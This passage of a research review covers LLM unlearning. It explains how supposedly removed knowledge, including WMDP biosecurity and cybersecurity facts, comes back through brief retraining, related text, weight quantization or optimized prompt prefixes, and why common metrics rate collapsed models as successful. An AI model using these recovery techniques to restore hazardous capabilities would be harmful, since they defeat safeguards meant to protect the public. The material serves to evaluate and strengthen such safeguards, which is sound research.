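where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so the relearning test serves as an estimate.

The researchers used four collections of facts: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU subjects, a version of WMDP with less overlap between questions, and invented birthdays. Llama-3-8B already knew much of the first three, and they taught it the birthdays. They split the forget facts into five groups of 157 and applied unlearning to all five. Then they retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. They compared the result with the original model after the same retraining:

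$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after retraining}}{\text{original model's accuracy on the fifth group after retraining}}$$

For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers. In these runs, unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. Much stronger unlearning didn't prevent this recovery. On the event dates, one RMU setting cut retain accuracy to 25%, yet accuracy on the forgotten dates was still high after retraining.

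The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format could raise any model's score. However, the recovery rate doesn't subtract lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65%, a model guessing among four options would score about 25%, which is a recovery rate of 38%. A rate of 88% would then mean that the unlearned model had regained about 80% of the original's lead over guessing.

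Deeb and Roger also ran two checks with the birthdays. First, they applied the same retraining to a model that had never been trained on any of them. It scored at most 31.2% on the fifth group, so learning the other four groups helped little with the fifth. Second, they built a model that was certain to retain the facts after unlearning, by teaching the birthdays to the first half of its layers and then unlearning them only in the second half. Its accuracy was 35% after unlearning and rose to 83% after retraining.

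With ordinary unlearning, the birthdays were much harder to recover. The recovery rate for gradient difference and training on incorrect answers was below 35%, about what the model that never knew the birthdays would achieve. The rate stayed high for RMU. Facts learned in brief fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than facts from the original training. This is another reason to be cautious about good results on TOFU, although the evidence comes from a single dataset.

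A model can pass this test and still retain the facts. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on four groups might leave the fifth hidden. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent facts.

### Training on loosely related text

The training text can come from outside the forget set. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, used general text on related subjects and made sure it didn't directly answer the test questions.

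In one experiment, researchers had Llama-2-7B memorize an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, applied unlearning, and then trained it on general facts about three main characters. They measured how closely the model's continuations of 15 passages matched the book. In another, they trained Zephyr-7B on general material related to WMDP questions, and a language model graded its answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10.

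| Method | Harry Potter excerpt, word overlap: unlearned → after further training | WMDP answers, grade: unlearned → after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.19 → 0.78 | 1.27 → 6.20 |
| Gradient difference | 0.23 → 0.53 | 1.29 → 6.13 |
| NPO | 0.03 → 0.72 | 1.29 → 4.97 |
| Before unlearning | 0.84 | 5.92 |

The novel provides better evidence, because a model can't work out the exact wording of a passage from general facts about the characters. The WMDP grades are harder to interpret because two of them ended up higher than the original model's. The further training may have taught the model something or improved its answers in other ways.

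A small experiment suggests how a fact can return after further training on text that doesn't contain it. Hu and colleagues made a model memorize lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark". After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". When the memorized lists had contained the pair seven times, the model produced "Mark" again in every test. When they had contained it three times, the model did so in 23% of tests, and when they had contained it once, it never did. Unlearning had made each name less likely in its context but had left the association between them, so restoring one name also restored the other.

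### Rounding the weights

Facts can also return without further training. Developers often quantize a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantization can undo unlearning.

With $N$ bits, the simplest method rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

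$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200 (real weights are far smaller, but only the ratios matter). The rounding step is 25 with four bits and about 1.56 with eight. If unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 34, four-bit rounding gives 25 for both values, and the change disappears. Eight-bit rounding gives 29.7 and 34.4, so most of the change remains.

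Unlearning methods usually change the weights only slightly, to protect the model's other abilities. Most weights therefore round to the same four-bit value as before unlearning. The few that cross a rounding boundary change by a whole step, so rounding replaces many small, coordinated changes with a few large ones.

The table shows how closely the models' continuations of Harry Potter passages matched the novels' text, measured by word overlap from 0 to 100. "Retain training" means ordinary training on the retain set, and "retain matching" means keeping the model's predictions on that set close to the original model's.

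| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with retain matching | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO with retain matching | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

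Zhang and colleagues report that, across the unlearning methods that protect the retain set, models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after four-bit rounding. On news articles, two other, more advanced rounding methods gave similar results. The model trained with gradient ascent alone kept none of the targeted knowledge before or after rounding, but it had also lost everything in the retain set.

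This is strong evidence that the model retained facts about the novels, because rounding uses no text from them and so can't add those facts. Rounding also left the retrained reference's score almost unchanged.

The researchers tried to prevent the recovery by making larger updates, but only to the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. With NPO and retain training, the four-bit model's score for verbatim recall stayed at zero. But larger updates can do more damage. In one gradient ascent run, the model's score on a test of factual knowledge fell from 6.7 to zero.

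### When the test teaches the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, object that many relearning tests may measure what the model learned during the test. They trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy also rose on held-out questions about other invented authors. The model couldn't have known anything about them, so it must have learned patterns that helped it pick the right option.

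The same rise in an unlearned model would look like a recovered fact. So besides holding back some questions, the researcher has to show that the other questions don't help a model guess the answers to the held-back ones.

Prompts can supply information too. In earlier work, an optimized prefix of 100 tokens had raised an unlearned model's accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions to nearly 55%. Each token came from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so the prefix could hold roughly

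$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

Specifying the right option for 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about $1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430$ bits, so the prefix had enough room for the answers. Feng and colleagues tested whether a prefix could carry answers in practice. They trained a Llama model on the test questions until it had memorized them, then optimized a prefix on that model. Adding the prefix raised the ordinary Llama model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

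These two results mean that a higher score after heavy prompt optimization is weak evidence of a retained fact. They don't prove that the earlier prefix contained answers, because the calculation shows only how much the prefix could hold, and the ordinary Llama model may have contained more biology knowledge than its first score showed.

The result can also depend on how the researcher scores the answers. After further training, unlearned models recovered most of their accuracy when they chose an answer letter, but not when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts. The difference was especially large for NPO. Without further training, Shone and Dunlap found that the answer texts revealed more than the letters did, so using a single format can mislead in either direction.

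Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers limit and disclose how much information a test could add to the model, and report results in several answer formats. They also suggest checking for memorization, for example by looking for a short prompt that makes the model reproduce a much longer text. Finding such a prompt is strong evidence that the text is still in the model, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is gone.

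Their objection doesn't explain every recovery. They cite an RMU model whose accuracy on the biosecurity questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after training on five retain samples. Five samples could teach the model the expected answer format, but they could hardly teach it the answers to hundreds of questions.

### Matched controls

The most direct answer to the objection is to give the same treatment to a model that never knew the facts. If the original model then scores $o$, the unlearned model $u$ and the retrained reference $r$, the share of the knowledge that the unlearned model retains is roughly

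$$\frac{u-r}{o-r}$$

In the Harry Potter results, the formula gives $(66.0-13.6)/(85.3-13.6)$, or 73%, for NPO with retain training after four-bit rounding. At full precision, the same model scored below the retrained reference, so the result would be negative.

Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment has this control, but their experiments on facts from the original training don't, because no version of Llama-3-8B exists without those facts. Some of the 88% recovery could therefore come from learned patterns. But they chose facts with little overlap, and a pattern would have to be very informative to explain most of the recovery.

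Without a retrained reference, researchers can train the unlearned model on data unrelated to the forget set. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems. The RMU version's accuracy on the biosecurity questions rose from 28% to 70%, close to the original model's 73%, while its MMLU accuracy fell from 63% to 59%. The model couldn't have learned virology from mathematics problems, and it hadn't become more capable overall, so it had probably retained most of the knowledge.

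The gradient difference version rose from 26% to 54%, but its MMLU accuracy also rose, from 25% to 55%, so the first gain may only mean that a damaged model had started working again. The same experiment also tested removing one direction from the models' hidden states, which produced gains for RMU. Removing random directions had no significant effect, so those gains depended on which direction was removed.

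### Why the facts come back

Two studies from 2026 offer different explanations. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked at the directions in which a model's internal vectors vary. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation across the forget set, and many minor ones for the rest. Unlearning mostly moved the vectors along the dominant directions. Further training often reversed more than 90% of that movement, but much less of the movement along the minor directions.

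With a simplified model of training, the researchers derive that after $T$ steps the reversed share in a direction with variance $\sigma^2$ is about

$$1 - e^{-c\sigma^2 T}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Suppose $cT = 3$. A direction with variance 1 has then recovered by 95%, and one with variance 0.01 by only 3%. The derivation assumes that the new training data varies mainly along the same dominant directions as the forget set.

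If this explanation is right, unlearning should last longer when it acts on the minor directions. The researchers therefore removed the dominant directions from the vectors before computing the unlearning loss. They tested the result on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, using Deeb and Roger's split between retraining and test facts. They also tried an earlier technique, CIR, which removes dominant directions from the weight updates.

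| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | not applicable |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU, minor directions | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU with CIR, minor directions | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR, minor directions | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MLP Breaking trains the outputs of the feed-forward layers to be perpendicular to their original values. The best combination recovered only 5.7 percentage points and lowered MMLU accuracy only slightly, from 65.1% to 64.7%. Without CIR, the change barely helped RMU, so the directions clearly matter and Xiao and colleagues' change to the loss isn't enough by itself.

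Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that facts return when the new training text has a similar sentence structure to the forgotten text. They made Llama-2-7B forget ten TOFU authors, then tried to recover those authors' full names with two kinds of training data. One asked about the same authors' birthplaces, jobs and other details, while the other asked for different authors' full names in nearly the same wording as the forgotten questions.

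The questions about different authors worked much better. In one gradient ascent run, training on them brought the forgotten names back within a few updates. Training on questions about the same authors recovered nothing, even though those questions often contained the forgotten names. The researchers counted only exact full names, which a model could hardly guess from the names of other people.

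An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had concluded that a shared topic between the training text and the forgotten facts matters most for recovering them. Yoon and colleagues found that BLUR had used different numbers of training steps for different topics. With equal numbers of steps, most of the difference in recovery disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even training on meaningless Latin filler text recovered about as much as training on text about the characters.

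They therefore suggest paraphrasing the forget set into many sentence forms before unlearning, which made the facts harder to recover and sped up forgetting. This fits the finding that output losses often suppress only one wording of a fact.

The two explanations may describe the same process. Sentences with the same structure probably share many dominant directions, so training on some of them would reverse changes to the others. Yoon and colleagues found that training on similarly worded text moved the weights in much the same direction as training on the forgotten text. However, neither study tested the other's explanation.

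### Moving the behaviour into a new model

If suppressed facts survive in the old weights, one solution is to use new weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean and a reference model on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the reference's output probabilities in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically.

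When they trained both models on Korean again, the bilingual one learned it much faster, so matching the reference model's outputs had not removed what it knew. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference. Tests with arithmetic gave the same pattern. A model can therefore pass a test that compares only behaviour and still retain what it was meant to lose.

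Distillation means training a new model to copy an existing one, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues propose applying ordinary unlearning first and then distilling the result. The new model learns to copy the unlearned model's behaviour without picking up the knowledge that model retains but no longer shows.

A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned weights instead of replacing them completely:

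$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the model starts from scratch. The damaged model then learns to match the unlearned one. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the computing power needed for retraining and required labels for 0.01% of the training data.

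That is still a lot of compute for a large model, and these language experiments used models with only 100 million weights. The new model also copies the faults of the old one. In the arithmetic test, RMU had cut accuracy to 62% on the problems the model should still solve, and distillation after RMU worked less well than distillation from a better starting model.

### Never learning it, or storing it separately

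A developer can leave the material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biological knowledge related to weapons. They used a list of key terms to flag suspicious documents. Their stronger filter removed every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total. A weaker filter used a small language model to return some of them in the last stage of training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch.

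The filtered models performed as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. They also resisted relearning the missing subject through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about it, more than ten times as much training as the best earlier safeguards withstood. This also helps answer Feng and colleagues' objection. If a model without the knowledge learns it so slowly even from directly relevant text, brief training on something else can't have taught an unlearned model most of it.

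Filtering itself took less than 1% of the training computation, but the developer has to do it before training, and a second version with different knowledge needs a second training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, try to avoid that expense with a method called GRAM. It adds a small module for each restricted subject to every feed-forward layer. The layer's output is

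$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the shared part, which is always on, each other $E_i$ is a module, and $m_i$ is 1 or 0 to switch it on or off. When the model trains on virology, for instance, the virology module always learns, while the shared weights learn only some of the time. Most of the specialized knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can later delete.

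The researchers trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. With four restricted subjects, one GRAM run closely matched five separately filtered models and used about a fifth of the training compute. The effect of deleting a module also withstood further training about as well as the effect of filtering did, whereas a standard unlearning method lost most of its effect. This relearning test used about half a million tokens per subject, far fewer than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

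GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels. Roland and colleagues score a model by the fraction of ordinary training that would give the same prediction loss, so a lower score on a restricted subject means the model knows less about it. GRAM scored 0.60 and the filtered model scored 0.85. The filtered model had learned from every unlabelled virology text, while in GRAM much of that knowledge probably went into the virology module.

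These scores measure how well the models predict text, not whether they can answer questions or help with a task. The researchers don't know how later training the models as chatbots would affect the separation. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, none of Anthropic's production models uses GRAM, and the company isn't sure that any ever will. Some restricted knowledge may be too closely connected with general knowledge for GRAM or filtering to separate them.

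A model that was never taught a subject can still use information about it supplied in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about the missing subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's hidden states on that subject largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses they tested withstood further training and such a passage together.

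## Why broken models can score as successful unlearning

Relearning tests and matched controls take extra work, so many comparisons of unlearning methods rely on a few automatic scores. Several of these scores measure only how much a model's answers differ from its original ones, so a model that can no longer write coherent text can score well.

### Word overlap

On TOFU, ROUGE-L is the share of the original answer's words that a reply matches. "Jorunn Vik was born in Bergen" has six words, so the five replies about her birthplace score as follows:

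| Reply | Words matched | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "Jorunn Vik was born in Bergen." | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |
| "Jorunn Vik was born in Aarhus." | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| "I do not know where Jorunn Vik was born." | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| "Bergen." (to a rephrased question, after a wrong city or a refusal) | 1 of 6 | 0.17 |
| "always always always always always" | 0 of 6 | 0.00 |

If a lower score means better forgetting, the output that repeats "always" ranks first, the one-word reply that reveals the fact ranks second, and the refusal ranks below both.

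The right target is the retrained reference's score. A model trained without any text about Vik would probably name some other city in the same kind of sentence and score 0.83. The reply naming Aarhus matches this target exactly, and the reply that repeats one word is furthest from it. But the full disclosure and the refusal are both 0.17 away, so even with this target, the ROUGE score doesn't show whether a reply contains the fact.

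In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect in real models. They made Llama-2-7B forget 10% of the TOFU authors with seven existing methods and with their own, DareU. In DareU, a small classifier estimates which part of the training data a reply came from, and reinforcement learning rewards replies that the classifier doesn't trace to the forget set.

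| Model or method | ROUGE, forget set | ROUGE, retain set | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.908 | 0.901 | 0.508 |
| Retrained reference | 0.381 | 0.917 | 0.669 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.739 |
| Preference training on "I don't know" | 0.028 | 0.804 | 0.530 |
| DareU | 0.407 | 0.797 | 0.564 |

Gradient ascent's retain score explains its perfect zero on the forget set. A model that doesn't know these authors should have scored 0.381. The right score also varies by question. The probability that the retrained reference gave to the true answer varied widely, because a model can guess some answers from its other training data but not others.

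Lu and colleagues also report a combined score, Tug-of-War. For the forget set, the retain set and a test set, they take one minus the model's distance from the reference, then multiply the three numbers. Gradient ascent scores 0.009, so the score does expose general collapse, but it penalizes degeneration limited to one topic much less. A model that wrote gibberish about the forgotten authors and matched the reference everywhere else would score $(1-0.381) \times 1 \times 1$, or 0.62, slightly better than the best of the seven existing methods, at 0.61.

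A privacy test can mislead in the same way. One common measure, the AUC of a membership inference attack, is the probability that a random text from the forget set looks more familiar to the model than a random text it was not trained on. In a second experiment, on abstracts of scientific papers, the retrained reference scored 0.58. SCRUB, an older method that trains a model to predict differently from a frozen copy of itself on the forget set, scored 0.03. SCRUB made the forgotten texts so abnormally unfamiliar that an attacker who reversed the guess would be right 97% of the time, yet its privacy would be rated excellent if lower scores were taken as better.

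### Accuracy near 25%

On a four-choice test, accuracy near 25% has at least three possible causes. The model may lack the relevant knowledge and pick answers at random. It may write something other than a letter, which some researchers count as a random guess. Or it may have collapsed and tend to output the same letter regardless of the question.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, probably saw the third case. They tested 12 unlearning methods on WMDP with software that compares the probabilities of the four letters, so even a broken model always gives an answer. After gradient ascent, Llama-3.1-8B got 314 of 1,273 biosecurity questions and 528 of 1,987 cybersecurity questions right. Gradient difference gave the same two totals, and SPUL, which trains a short artificial prompt, gave 313 and 529. Two models that guessed independently would match on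 both subjects well under once in a thousand tries. Most likely all three models picked the same letter almost every time, and that letter was correct for about a quarter of the questions.

The damage to these models showed in their accuracy on general subjects, which fell from 66% to between 24% and 27%. But a damaged model can still score well on such questions. On Qwen3-32B, gradient ascent raised perplexity on Wikipedia text about tenfold and gradient difference raised it 29-fold, yet both models still answered 82% of the general questions correctly. Picking one of four letters is evidently much easier for a model than predicting ordinary prose.

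### Truth ratio and forget quality

TOFU's own scores avoid word overlap by comparing probabilities. For each question $x$, Maini and colleagues supply a paraphrase $\tilde y$ of the true answer and a set $W$ of wrong answers in the same form. The truth ratio is

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} p(w \mid x)^{1/|w|}}{p(\tilde y \mid x)^{1/|\tilde y|}}$$

The exponents turn each answer's probability into an average per token. A ratio near 0 means the model gives the true answer a much higher average probability than false answers, and a ratio near 1 means it gives them about the same.

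The ratio doesn't show how probable the answers are. A model that has never read about Vik might give both Bergen and the wrong cities an average probability of 0.3 per token, which makes $R = 1$. A broken model might give all of them 0.000001, which also makes $R = 1$. This is probably why gradient ascent has a higher truth ratio than the retrained reference in the results of Lu and colleagues, who treat higher values as better.

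Forget quality compares the truth ratios of two models over the whole forget set. Let $F_u(r)$ be the share of forget questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most $r$, and $F_r(r)$ the same share for the retrained reference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes the largest gap between the two curves:

$$D = \max_r \left| F_u(r) - F_r(r) \right|$$

Forget quality is the p-value of this test, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. For $n$ questions, it is roughly $2e^{-nD^2}$ unless $D$ is very small.

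Forget quality depends heavily on the number of questions. At the same gap of 0.2, it is about 0.40 for the 40 questions on two authors and about 0.0000002 for the 400 questions on twenty. A method can therefore appear to fail on larger forget sets even if it gets no further from the reference. A high value on a small forget set may only mean that there were too few questions to detect a difference.

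The test also compares the two sets of ratios as a whole, without matching them by question. If a model keeps Vik's birthplace and forgets another author's far too thoroughly, the errors can offset each other.

The forget quality calculation uses only fixed answers, not text the model generates, so it can miss degenerate output. The K-FADE model that repeated "Hina" when asked about an author's genre had a forget quality of 0.87. The score detects a collapse only if the damage changes the ratios, as it did in the collapse that Zhang and colleagues saw after gradient ascent.

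### Perplexity

Researchers calculate perplexity either on text that a model writes, to measure fluency, or on fixed text from another source, to check that the model still predicts ordinary language.

Repetitive output can do very well on the first measure, because after a few repeats the next word is easy to predict. Suppose a model writes "always" twenty times and gives the first one a probability of 0.001, the second 0.3 and each of the others 0.95. The average negative log-probability is

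$$\frac{6.91 + 1.20 + 18 \times 0.051}{20} \approx 0.45$$

and the perplexity is $e^{0.45}$, or about 1.6. A normal sentence might score 10 or more. A separate model used as a judge would probably give a similar result, since it sees the earlier repeats too.

Lu and colleagues asked how an invented author's father had influenced the author's books, and compared three replies by the log-probability that the original model assigned to them. The memorized answer scored −0.007, the retrained reference's answer −1.00, and a collapsed model's reply, the word "keen" over and over, −1.50. A method that only lowers this number would rate "keen" above the reference's answer. If the figures are averages per token, as their size suggests, "keen" also has a perplexity of only 4.5, low enough to pass a fluency check. DareU's classifier did rank the reference's answer first, at 0.006 on a scale where lower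 is better, compared with 0.28 for "keen". But this is a single example, and the classifier doesn't measure coherence.

Perplexity on fixed text rises when a model breaks, but only on text that triggers the damage. On WMDP, Ataee and Triantafillou found that RMU multiplied Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity on the forget texts by about $10^4$ but didn't change its perplexity on Wikipedia text. For NPO, the factors were $10^{31}$ and 1.1. A developer who checked only ordinary text would have missed the damage to both models.

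Llama-3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a model that considered all of them equally likely would have a perplexity of about 128,000. If the original perplexity was around 10, that is a rise by a factor of about $10^4$. NPO raised perplexity by far more than this, so the model was giving the correct tokens much less probability than blind guessing would, which ignorance can't explain. Ataee and Triantafillou regard a rise in perplexity on the forget texts as compatible with successful unlearning, but a rise this large takes the model well away from any retrained reference.

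### When the best score goes to repetitive text

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, show what can happen when researchers choose a setting by its score. Their method, CLReg, adds a term to an existing unlearning loss such as SimNPO's. It pulls the model's internal vector for a forget text, $f$, towards the vector for a paraphrase, $f^+$, and pushes it away from the vector for a retain text, $r$. One version of the term is

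$$-2\tau \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{s(f, f^+) - s(f, r)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to small differences. A further constant, $\lambda$, sets the strength of the whole term.

Their forget score starts from several measures, including ROUGE, the probability of the original answer and the logarithm of forget quality. For each measure $m$ it calculates how far the unlearned model has moved from the original model towards the retrained reference:

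$$\text{progress} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{|m_{\text{unlearned}} - m_{\text{original}}|}{|m_{\text{reference}} - m_{\text{original}}|}\right)$$

The forget score is the harmonic mean of these values, and the overall unlearning score is the harmonic mean of the forget score and utility.

Because progress is capped at 1, overshooting the reference is not penalized. With the ROUGE scores that Lu and colleagues reported, gradient ascent gets $0.908/0.527$, or 1.72, which the cap reduces to a perfect 1. DareU, whose score was almost the same as the reference's, gets 0.95.

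Tang and Khanna tried five values of $\lambda$ on Llama-3.2-3B and had each resulting model answer all 400 forget questions. A gibberish classifier estimated the probability that each reply was clean text. They also trained each model briefly on 40 of the forget questions and measured how much of the forgotten material came back, on a scale where 0 means none.

| Strength $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
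|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning score | 0.688 | 0.766 | 0.781 | 0.785 | 0.780 |
| Probability of clean text | 0.868 | 0.887 | 0.781 | 0.585 | 0.481 |
| Share of the most frequent four-word sequence | 6% | 8% | 23% | 47% | 62% |
| Recovery after further training | 0.310 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

The model got its best unlearning score at $\lambda = 1$, where a single four-word sequence made up nearly half of all four-word sequences in its output. Its text was most coherent at $\lambda = 0.3$. Tang and Khanna explain that degenerate text also avoids reproducing the original answer, and conclude that "the metric is blind to output usability". None of 13 general test scores fell by more than 0.037, so the damage was limited to the forgotten topic. The model never refused a question at any setting.

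They also argue that the gains at $\lambda = 1$ are real, because privacy and resistance to relearning improved as well. That is fair as a comparison with SimNPO alone. But the model resisted relearning best at 0.3, and raising $\lambda$ to 1 added repetition for only a slightly higher score. The differences between 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 are no larger than the variation between repeated runs at $\lambda = 1$, which had a standard deviation of 0.005. Choosing 1.0 over 0.5, as the paper does for all its main results, therefore made the replies much worse with no measurable gain.

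The same score also did not reflect excessive forgetting on news articles. Adding CLReg to gradient difference raised the unlearning score from 0.476 to 0.563, even though the MUSE privacy score, which should be zero, went from −88 (too little forgetting) to +100 (too much).

Models that read images can break in the same way. 王 (2026) reports in *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？*, an article for the newspaper *China Science Daily*, that a team at Hefei University of Technology applied an existing unlearning method to such a model. When the team asked which city a certain person lived in, the model repeated one word. When they asked about the hair colour of a person in a photograph, it gave the same word again. Anyone can answer the second question by looking at the picture, so the model had lost more than private facts.

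Shi Zenglin, who leads the team, said that if a test measured only how much less private information a model revealed, a model that could barely produce coherent text might score very well. The team therefore scores coherence separately. The report doesn't name the method that failed or say how often this happened.

### TRIAGE: where the model changed

Ataee and Triantafillou designed TRIAGE to show what kind of change produced a forgetting score. They use three sets of text: the forget set, adjacent text from the same field that the model should still handle, and generic text from Wikipedia. For each set, they measure how sensitive the model's loss is to each weight before and after unlearning.

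For a set of texts $C$, the sensitivity of weight $\theta_i$ is the average squared derivative of the loss:

$$F_i(C;\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

Squaring prevents texts that push a weight in opposite directions from cancelling out. For example, derivatives of 3 and −3 average to zero, but their squares average to 9. If $\theta'$ are the weights after unlearning, the shift for that set of texts is

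$$\Delta(C) = \frac{\lVert F(C;\theta) - F(C;\theta')\rVert}{\lVert F(C;\theta)\rVert} \times 100\%$$

Write $\Delta_F$, $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_G$ for the shifts on forget, adjacent and generic text. TRIAGE assigns a model to the first class that fits:

1. **No-op:** all three shifts are below 1.5%.
2. **Globally destructive:** $\Delta_G$ is above 1% and at least 0.75 times the larger of $\Delta_F$ and $\Delta_A$.
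3. **Partially localized:** $\Delta_A$ is smaller than $\Delta_F$.
4. **Collateral-dominant:** $\Delta_A$ is at least as large as $\Delta_F$.

The 0.75 cutoff comes from a gap in the data. None of the 65 WMDP runs that had changed the model had a ratio between 0.66 and 0.85. TRIAGE also reports perplexity and a measure of how sharply the loss curves around the current weights, but neither affects the class.

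A large shift doesn't show that knowledge is gone. Ataee and Triantafillou say the model may have lost the knowledge, suppressed it, rerouted it or begun to express it differently.

They applied the 12 methods to Llama-3.2-3B, Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. The table shows some of the WMDP results for Llama-3.1-8B. ATU is a method that acts on embeddings, Adaptive RMU is a variant of RMU, and LoKU trains a small set of added weights. The last column gives the rise in WMDP accuracy, in percentage points, after brief training on 50 documents from the forget set.

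| Method | Class | $\Delta_F$ | $\Delta_A$ | $\Delta_G$ | WMDP accuracy | General accuracy | Gain from relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | – | – | – | 57% | 66% | – |
| ATU | No-op | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.21% | 57% | 66% | 0.3 |
| RMU | Partially localized | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | 29% | 65% | 27.4 |
| Adaptive RMU | Collateral-dominant | 6.43% | 6.62% | 0.50% | 26% | 61% | 30.2 |
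| NPO | Collateral-dominant | 6.06% | 12.24% | 1.85% | 40% | 63% | 15.9 |
| LoKU | Globally destructive | 14.21% | 14.41% | 12.20% | 23% | 25% | 1.2 |
| Gradient ascent | Globally destructive | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | 26% | 27% | 0.0 |

ATU, OBLIVIATE and a method called RSV barely changed the model. RMU changed how the model processed hazardous and adjacent text, but not generic text. Gradient ascent, by contrast, caused its largest shift on Wikipedia text. Its shift on the forget set was smaller than RMU's, so measuring only the forget set would have made it look less disruptive than RMU.

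RMU was the only method in its class on this model, and it barely qualified because the uncertainty ranges for its forget and adjacent shifts overlap. A method's class also depends on the model. RMU was a no-op on Qwen3-32B and collateral-dominant on Zephyr, so a class describes one run rather than the method in general.

On TOFU, most methods left the model almost unchanged. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that removing a few recently learned documents may require very little change, so this result could mean success or failure. For NPO, SimNPO and RMU, failure seems more likely, because perplexity on the forget set rose by no more than about 2%. A model retrained without the forget set would have noticeably higher perplexity on its answers.

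The shifts also poorly predict which adjacent knowledge a model loses. With DPO, the shift on adjacent text was 17.8%, more than twice the shift on the forget set, but accuracy on adjacent subjects fell by only 6.6% of its original value. Ataee and Triantafillou compared the forget set with adjacent material for all 12 methods, once by shifts and once by lost accuracy. The two comparisons had almost no correlation (−0.13). They suggest using TRIAGE to select models for further testing, which seems the right use for it.

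### Models that look resistant because they are broken

Judged only by WMDP accuracy and relearning, gradient ascent would be the best method in the table, because its accuracy was near chance and further training recovered nothing.

RMU's accuracy rose from 29% to 57%, the original level, while its general accuracy stayed at 65%, so the gain didn't come from repairing a damaged model. The 50 documents could hardly have supplied the answers to more than 3,000 questions, so most of the knowledge must have survived unlearning.

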